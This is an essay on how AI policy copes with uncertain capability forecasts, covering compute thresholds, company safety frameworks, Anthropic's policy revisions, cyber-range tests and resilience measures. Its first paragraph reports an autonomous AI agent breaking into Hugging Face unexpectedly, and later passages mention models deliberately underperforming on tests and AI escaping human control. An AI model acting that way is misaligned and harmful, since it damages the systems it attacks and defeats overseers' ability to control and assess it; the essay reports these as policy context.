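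An AI ability can also cause harm before anyone tries to use it for harm. In July 2026 an AI agent running on two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) describes this as the first reported case of an autonomous agent carrying out an unexpected cyber operation. The outcome depended more on how well OpenAI contained its agent and how well Hugging Face defended itself than on adoption by criminals, so criminal adoption would have been the wrong thing to forecast.

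Each of these factors adds uncertainty. Suppose an effect is proportional to capability, adoption and the weakness of defences, with independent standard deviations of 2.45, 1.5 and 1.5 doublings. (The last two are invented.) The standard deviation of the effect is then

√(2.45² + 1.5² + 1.5²) ≈ 3.2 doublings.

A perfect forecast of capability would only reduce this to 2.1. In practice the factors aren't independent. Better AI is likely to attract more users, which widens the range of outcomes, but it can also help defenders, which narrows it.

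### When waiting is worth it

Waiting gives forecasters more data and a shorter period to predict. Suppose legislators have the same 12 quarters of data as before and want a law that suits AI as it will be in three years. If they wait a year to decide, they will have 16 quarters of data and only eight left to predict. The forecast's standard deviation falls from 2.45 to 1.73 doublings, and the average loss from preparing for the wrong level falls from 3.4 to 2.4. Waiting is therefore worth about as much as avoiding one doubling of unnecessary preparation.

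This works only if the law can take effect within two years of the decision. If the lead time is three years, waiting a year also postpones the law by a year. Legislators still have to predict 12 quarters ahead, and the extra data reduce the standard deviation only to 2.29 doublings and the average loss by 0.2. Waiting is then worthwhile only if going a year without the law adds less than 0.2 to the loss.

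How much legislators learn also depends on what they do while they wait. The EU's obligations for providers of general-purpose models applied for a year before the European Commission could enforce them. The Commission says its AI Office, which supervises these models, used that year to gather information from providers, discuss their risk assessments with them and prepare for enforcement. Because the obligations already applied, the EU gave up less protection than it would have by delaying them altogether. The delay to the high-risk rules gives up more protection, and will have been worth it only if the missing standards arrive and are good.

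Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a campaign group that Soares interviewed, argues against waiting for a serious incident to provide clear evidence and political support. She warns that some dangers, including biological ones, may give no visible sign beforehand. Her argument is strongest for harms that would be both large and irreversible. If people can repair the harm, as when a chatbot gives poor customer service, an early incident may show what a law should cover without doing much damage.

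Another reason to wait is that future AI systems might help solve the problems that AI creates. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that some problems can wait for such help, but argue that others will arrive too early, or that the chance to deal with them will pass before help comes. If they are right, legislators need to know the order in which AI abilities will arrive as well as the dates. For example, AI that helps design weapons could appear a year before AI that helps defend against them, and a forecast of general capability would not show that gap.

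## Policies that use forecasts and policies that need fewer of them

Policymakers who distrust forecasts can still act, because some policies need much less prediction than others. Bengio and colleagues say policymakers face an "evidence dilemma", because AI changes quickly but evidence about its risks builds up slowly. If a government acts early, its measures may turn out to be useless or harmful, but if it waits for better evidence, it may be unprepared when the harm comes.

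Governments, researchers and AI companies have tried or proposed four ways of dealing with this. In each of them, somebody still has to predict something:

| Approach | Example | What someone has to predict |
|---|---|---|
| Plan for a predicted ability | Pausing before AI can automate AI research | Roughly when the ability will arrive |
| Set a fixed threshold | The EU's limit of 10^25 operations of training compute | How fast training becomes more efficient and how fast the frontier moves |
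| Set a trigger rule, which requires a stated action once a stated ability appears | AI companies' safety frameworks | How far AI can advance between a test and the time when safeguards are ready |
| Choose measures that help in many futures | Better cyber defence, incident reporting | The direction of progress, and whether society could recover from the harm |

### Pausing before a predicted date

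Lifland and colleagues expect AI that can replace human AI researchers in 2027 and conclude that companies should pause or greatly slow frontier development now. They don't believe companies are on track to make such a system reliably pursue the goals its developers intend. They also think China could probably steal the training method and perhaps the model itself. Their ideal is an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement.

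Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, adds a plan in case negotiations fail. Under this plan, if China's government seems determined to race to superintelligence regardless, US companies would resume work as slowly as they can without losing to China. Lifland expects it would take many years of slowdown to make the risk very small. The US lead over China is much shorter than that, so the first plan depends on an agreement.

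Planning for a predicted ability makes most sense when the harm would be irreversible and come with little warning. For example, a superhuman AI researcher might already be working on its successor by the time anyone observed it. The weakness of such planning is that the predicted date is unreliable. Lifland and colleagues changed their minds because of a speed-up that had looked very unlikely under their own model only months earlier.

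How much an error in the forecast date matters depends on how much harm a pause does. Suppose a pause would certainly prevent a loss of 100 but would cause a loss of 5 for each year it lasts. Delaying the pause by a year avoids a loss of 5 but risks a loss of 100, so it is worthwhile only if the chance of the AI arriving in that year is below 5%. Someone who raises their probability of arrival in 2027 from 20% to 60% should support an immediate pause both before and after the revision. If each year of the pause caused a loss of 30, the threshold would be 30%, and the same revision would change the decision from waiting to pausing.

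An open-ended ban depends even less on a forecast date. The philosopher Toby Ord puts the median date for transformative AI at 2038, more than ten years later than Lifland and colleagues do, but he also favours a moratorium on superintelligence. He prefers a moratorium to a pause because a pause implies that development will resume automatically, whereas someone would have to make the case for lifting a moratorium.

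Dario Amodei accepts much of the worry but rejects a pause. In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow the improvement of their models so that work on preventing harm can keep up. In November, Amodei (2026) called a complete stop "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Amodei and Lifland disagree less about when powerful AI will arrive than about how long safety research will take and whether the US can gain that time without China's agreement.

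### The EU's threshold of 10^25 operations

The EU's AI Act uses a threshold for training compute, so it does not have to predict when AI will reach a given capability. It presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its developer used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP) to train it. The developer then has the additional duties for the most capable models, such as testing for dangerous behaviour. A developer can argue that a model above the threshold lacks those capabilities, and the European Commission can apply the duties to a model below it.

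The main advantage of training compute is that a developer can calculate it before training starts. Nobody has to design a test for an ability that no model has yet, and a model can't hide its training compute by performing badly on purpose. The threshold works well as an easy way to decide which models deserve a closer look.

It gets less accurate every year. If algorithmic efficiency improves 3.5-fold a year, as Whitfill and colleagues estimated, performance that took 10^25 FLOP in December 2023, when legislators agreed on the Act, takes about 2.3 × 10^23 FLOP three years later. Chips also became cheaper to use. Together, the two trends cut the cost of reaching a given level of performance about 5.2-fold a year, or about 140-fold in three years. A training run that cost $50 million would cost around $350,000 after three years.

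Helen Toner's *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* distinguishes two kinds of policy target. A frontier target covers the most advanced models, whatever they can do. A fixed-capability target covers any model with a particular ability, such as helping a novice attack a power grid. This distinction helps explain why no fixed compute threshold can work for long. The threshold has to rise to keep targeting the frontier, because training runs have been growing about fivefold a year, but it has to fall to keep targeting a fixed ability, because better algorithms let models reach that ability with less compute.

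| Aim of the threshold | December 2023 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The most advanced models | 10^25 FLOP | 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP |
| One fixed level of ability | 10^25 FLOP | 2.3 × 10^23 FLOP |

The two thresholds differ more than 5,000-fold after three years, and the EU's number lies between them. It is at least 50 times too low to single out frontier models, since the largest training run Epoch AI lists took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. It is also too high to cover every model that matches the ones legislators had in mind in 2023. The Commission can change the number without a new law, but it first has to decide which aim matters more and then estimate how fast the relevant trend will move before the next update.

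Lowering the threshold to 2.3 × 10^23 FLOP would also impose the strictest duties on most general-purpose models, including many from small companies, because the Commission's guidelines of July 2025 use 10^23 FLOP as a sign that a model is general-purpose. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026) models the same difficulty for rules that restrict access to dangerous AI. As an ability becomes cheaper to reproduce, more people and organisations have reason to acquire it, and the gap widens between those who want it and those the rules allow to have it.

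Training compute also leaves out the computation a model uses when it answers. Two models trained with the same number of operations can achieve very different results if one reasons for longer or makes more attempts.

### How large a safety margin has to be

A trigger rule relies on measuring the ability itself. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the Centre for the Governance of AI, Anthropic was the first company to publish a framework of this kind, in September 2023. Eleven other companies have followed, and lawmakers in California, New York and the EU have built on these frameworks.

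The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two main levels for each kind of danger it tracks. At the High level, OpenAI needs safeguards before it releases a model, and at the Critical level it also needs them during development. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* adds alert thresholds, which are meant to give warning if a model might reach a dangerous level before the next round of tests.

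An alarm that goes off at the dangerous level itself comes too late, because building safeguards takes time. Suppose a company tests its models every *i* quarters and then needs *r* quarters to prepare. In the worst case, a model passes the warning level just after a test. AI then has *τ* = *i* + *r* quarters to advance before the safeguards are ready. If it advances by *g* doublings a quarter on average, the gap between the warning level and the dangerous level should be at least

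*gτ* + *z* × *K*√(*τ* + *τ*²/*m*)

doublings. The first term covers the expected progress. The second covers forecast error, using the formula for a random walk, and *z* is 1.645 for a margin that is large enough 95% of the time.

With the values from the earlier illustrations (half a doubling a quarter, *K* = 0.5 and 12 quarters of data), a company that tests every quarter and needs one quarter to prepare should set the alarm 2.3 doublings, or a factor of 4.8, below the dangerous level. If it tests every two quarters, the factor rises to 8.5.

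A trigger rule needs no date, but the size of its margin depends on a forecast of how fast progress will be. If progress speeds up to one doubling a quarter and the company doesn't notice, the 8.5-fold margin is large enough only 54% of the time instead of 95%. Forecasting nine months ahead to set the margin is still much easier than forecasting for a law that takes three years.

### Anthropic's sixfold buffer

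The first versions of all three companies' frameworks tied tests to effective compute, which combines training compute with algorithmic efficiency. OpenAI planned new tests after every twofold increase, Anthropic after every fourfold increase and Google DeepMind after every sixfold increase. If effective compute grows 17-fold a year, these increases take about 3, 6 and 7.5 months. Anthropic also planned to test at least every three months, and aimed for a sixfold buffer between the level that would trigger a warning in its tests and the dangerous level.

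A model that passed the warning level just after one test could grow fourfold before the next, leaving only a further 1.5-fold growth in which to prepare safeguards. At 17-fold growth a year, Anthropic would have had less than two months. It would have had more time if the three-month limit had triggered a test before the model grew fourfold.

Anthropic couldn't measure the buffer in practice. In its review of the policy's first year, Anthropic (2026) reported that one round of tests finished three days late. In one area, it didn't design the tests to establish the sixfold buffer, because its methods couldn't predict with confidence how a larger model would perform. In October 2024, Anthropic replaced the buffer with informal estimates of future progress and extended the three-month limit to six months to give its staff time to run better tests.

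Better tests are worth having, and three days hardly matter. But a longer interval requires a wider margin, and Anthropic lengthened the interval in the same revision that dropped the fixed margin. The company said it might need quantitative predictions in future if abilities stopped improving as smoothly with scale.

A larger change came in February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in its July version, separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and states that Anthropic "cannot commit to following" those recommendations "unilaterally". Anthropic argues that if one careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful ones will set the pace. It still promises to delay development or deployment as needed in two situations. In the first, Anthropic has a highly capable model, or will soon have one, and has clear evidence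 that no competitor is close behind. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level has strong safety measures.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that the change broke promises people had relied on when making important decisions. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post on the Effective Altruism Forum, replies that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if competitors made no similar commitments. GovAI thinks it is better for the company to be honest about these limits than to keep commitments it wouldn't follow. All three positions suggest that a trigger rule is weakest when the company bound by it can also rewrite it. A legislature can fix this by putting the rule into law, but a badly chosen threshold would then take longer to correct.

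### What the EU asks developers to predict

The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) uses trigger rules and forecasts together. The code is voluntary, but developers can follow it to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. Developers of the most capable models define risk tiers and describe the safeguards each tier would need. They also set points during a model's life for additional, lighter tests, and leave a safety margin for improvements that come after a test.

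Developers must also estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier their models have reached so far. A range of dates or a probability distribution is enough, and they can use surveys or forecasts made jointly with other companies. They must state their assumptions and explain how uncertain the estimate is.

A bad forecast doesn't change which safeguards are required, because those depend on the tier a model reaches, but it can leave too little time to build them. The Commission's AI Office could also check each company's past forecasts. If a company repeatedly reached new tiers earlier than it had predicted, the office would have good reason to ask for wider margins. The company might then predict early dates to be safe, but that would be less of a problem than predicting late ones.

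### From a small network to the hardest one

Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) show how much can change from one round to the next. AISI builds simulated computer networks in which a model has to carry out a chain of attacks, starting from initial access. These networks have had no active defenders, no defensive tools and no penalty for setting off alerts.

In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to take over the institute's small, weakly defended network. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. On 1 December, the institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* that both GPT-6 models had taken over its hardest network, without help, in every completed run. Unlike the first network, this one was hardened and had no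 deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168.

A setup error had given the models extra access at the start, and their safeguards were off, so the result doesn't show that they could break into a well-defended company. But GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's leading model in July, had never succeeded on the same network, and GPT-6 Astra was available by September. A company that tested every six months could have seen the success rate go from zero to 100% between one test and the next.

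Part of this jump comes from counting only completed attacks, which hides earlier progress on the individual steps. More finely graded tests give earlier warning. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares the same two models on challenges that involve finding flaws in real software and hardware:

| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
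| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

This is fast progress for one generation, but GPT-5.6 Sol's scores were already well above zero. A company could set a warning threshold at 10% on the hard challenges, and scores would still have room to rise above it. Oddly, GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on hard challenges than on easy ones, so the labels may not describe difficulty for AI very well.

The institute's estimates of the trend also became outdated quickly. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that in November 2025 the institute estimated that models' time horizons on cybersecurity tasks were doubling every eight months. In February 2026 it revised this to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the revised trend too. Over a six-month testing interval, time horizons would grow 1.7-fold at the first rate and 2.4-fold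 at the second, so a margin based on the first estimate would have needed to be over 40% larger within three months.

### A trigger that went off on a forecast

A trigger rule can depend on a forecast, as Anthropic's threshold for automated research does. Anthropic considers the threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. It also considers the threshold met if it comes to "observe or expect" a doubled rate of AI progress that is plausibly due largely to automation and seems likely to lead to even faster progress. A doubled rate means two years of ordinary progress in one, so if effective compute normally grew ninefold in a year, it would have to grow 81-fold.

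The threshold was hard to define. Anthropic revised it in July 2026 to exclude cases where AI made research much faster but other factors slowed it by as much. In August it judged that the acceleration was still less than twofold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the models in use on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

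*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) adds that METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from the unredacted report's figures. That is 1.5% below the threshold, a difference far too small to measure. Most of the researchers involved at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the acceleration had not crossed the threshold by July.

On 9 November, Anthropic stated that Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, did not appear to meet the threshold. The next day, it told investors that it had met the threshold, citing its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models rather than its observations of current ones. According to Zinner, the statements are compatible because the first concerns a single model and the second concerns the direction of Anthropic's research.

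The rule sensibly included expectations, because benchmark scores show faster research only after it has produced a model. Anthropic admitted to investors on 2 November that it had previously noticed a significant acceleration only afterwards. But expectations are much harder for outsiders to check than test results. METR reported that Anthropic's redactions covered forecasts for future models, and the company didn't tell investors which models it had in mind or when it expected them.

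The policy's planned responses include extensive logging of AI development, ambitious security research and systematic checks of Claude's behaviour. It also requires an outside review of any heavily redacted risk report that covers a model above the threshold, but it doesn't require Anthropic to stop. According to Anthropic (2026), the July version was still current on 2 December.

### A waiting period for each new model

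*Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that on 30 November Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. The pause went further than Anthropic's policy required. Amodei also proposed five elements for a law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators working inside companies, limits on how fast AI improves itself, and control over the pace of frontier development.

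Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that Anthropic's first steps include delaying the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company will also wait 14 days after training each frontier model before using it to improve the abilities of future models. Amodei proposed that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

A waiting period doesn't require policymakers to choose a date or define a dangerous level of AI, because it restarts with every new frontier model. How much it slows progress depends on how often those models arrive. If a new one takes three months to develop and all capability research stops during the wait, a 14-day wait slows progress by about 13%, and a wait of 60 to 90 days slows it by 40–50%. The true effect would be smaller, because researchers can keep working with older models.

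In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) considers a 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate and assumes, for the sake of argument, that runaway self-improvement would take six more generations of Claude. Six such waits would add 12 weeks, while the proposed legal minimum would add about a year. Whether a year is enough depends on how long it takes to make such systems safe, which nobody can yet forecast well.

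### Time to adapt before an ability spreads

For dangers from misuse, Toner proposes relying on an "adaptation buffer", the time between an ability's first appearance and its spread. The first models with a new ability are usually expensive and under their developer's control. The ability then gets cheaper, and eventually someone releases a comparable model that anyone can download. During the buffer, society knows what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare, for example by helping power companies improve their security, screening orders for synthetic DNA or stockpiling protective equipment.

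This approach replaces much of the forecast with an observation. Lawfare described Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 as a leading indicator because it was the first model to show a certain level of ability related to bioweapons. People could start preparing for similar models that anyone could download without having predicted when the first one would appear.

However, estimating the length of the buffer also requires a forecast. Suppose training a model with some dangerous ability first costs $100 million, and an attacker can afford $1 million. If the cost falls 5.2-fold a year, the attacker can afford it after about 2.8 years. If a company releases a similar model for free, the attacker can have it much sooner. In AISI's 2025 tests of cyber abilities, models that anyone could download were 6 to 10 months behind the frontier. The institute later found narrower gaps, but warned that this might not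 hold for the jumps seen with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

A buffer helps only if defenders can finish in time. If a power company needs 20 months to rebuild its security and the buffer lasts eight, it has to start 12 months before the ability appears at the frontier. The company still needs a forecast, although a 12-month forecast is easier than a 20-month one. Toner therefore recommends better forecasts of specific dangerous abilities and modest delays in their spread, but opposes restricting access indefinitely. As the necessary computing power shrank, enforcement would have to reach ever more people.

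Toner doesn't claim that adaptation solves every problem. It may be too slow if several new dangers arrive within a few years. It also seems poorly suited to AI systems that escape human control, since the danger could come from the first such system rather than from cheap copies of it.

### Resilience and a wide range of dates

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor rely on forecasts even less. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI will change society over decades, as electricity did, and that governments should concentrate on resilience, which includes limiting the damage when something goes wrong. They favour measures such as incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers, more technical expertise in government and help for defenders who want to use AI.

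Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) set out a similar idea more formally. Most AI policies are meant to influence which systems developers build or how widely those systems spread. Adaptation instead reduces the expected harm from a given AI ability at a given level of use, by helping people avoid harmful uses, defend against them or repair the damage. For example, hospitals can prevent an attack on their records, detect one quickly or keep backups.

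Measures like these are often worthwhile across a wide range of forecasts. A programme that costs 1 and would halve a loss of 100 is worth the money if the chance of that loss is above 2%. People with very different forecasts can therefore support it, as long as they agree that the danger is real and will persist. Backups and faster detection would also help against attackers who don't use AI.

Some resilience policies still depend on an implicit forecast. Narayanan and Kapoor support open models and competition between developers, because spreading AI widely avoids a single point of failure and gives more people the tools to defend themselves. They acknowledge that these policies could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. Unlike incident reporting, these policies therefore depend on the assumption that AI will remain an ordinary technology, at least long enough for society to adjust.

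Ord recommends preparing for a wide range of dates instead of the most convenient one. Ord's 80% interval for transformative AI runs from about three years to more than a hundred. A town near a volcano faces a similar problem if some experts expect an eruption within a year and others in ten years or more. It needs an evacuation plan now, in case the eruption comes too soon for anything else, but it should also start building earthworks to divert the lava. Governments can likewise prepare emergency powers for next year while they train specialists and negotiate treaties that may take a decade.

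Even this advice depends on a rough forecast when money or people are scarce. Ord points out that the risk of AI arriving before a five-year project is finished might cut the project's expected value by 20%, or even by half. If the project would otherwise do ten times as much good as a one-year project, it would still be five to eight times as valuable. The one-year project is better only if the five-year one would lose more than 90% of its value. Lifland and colleagues give much earlier dates for AI's arrival, which could plausibly make the loss over five years that large, so they might drop a long project that Ord would start.
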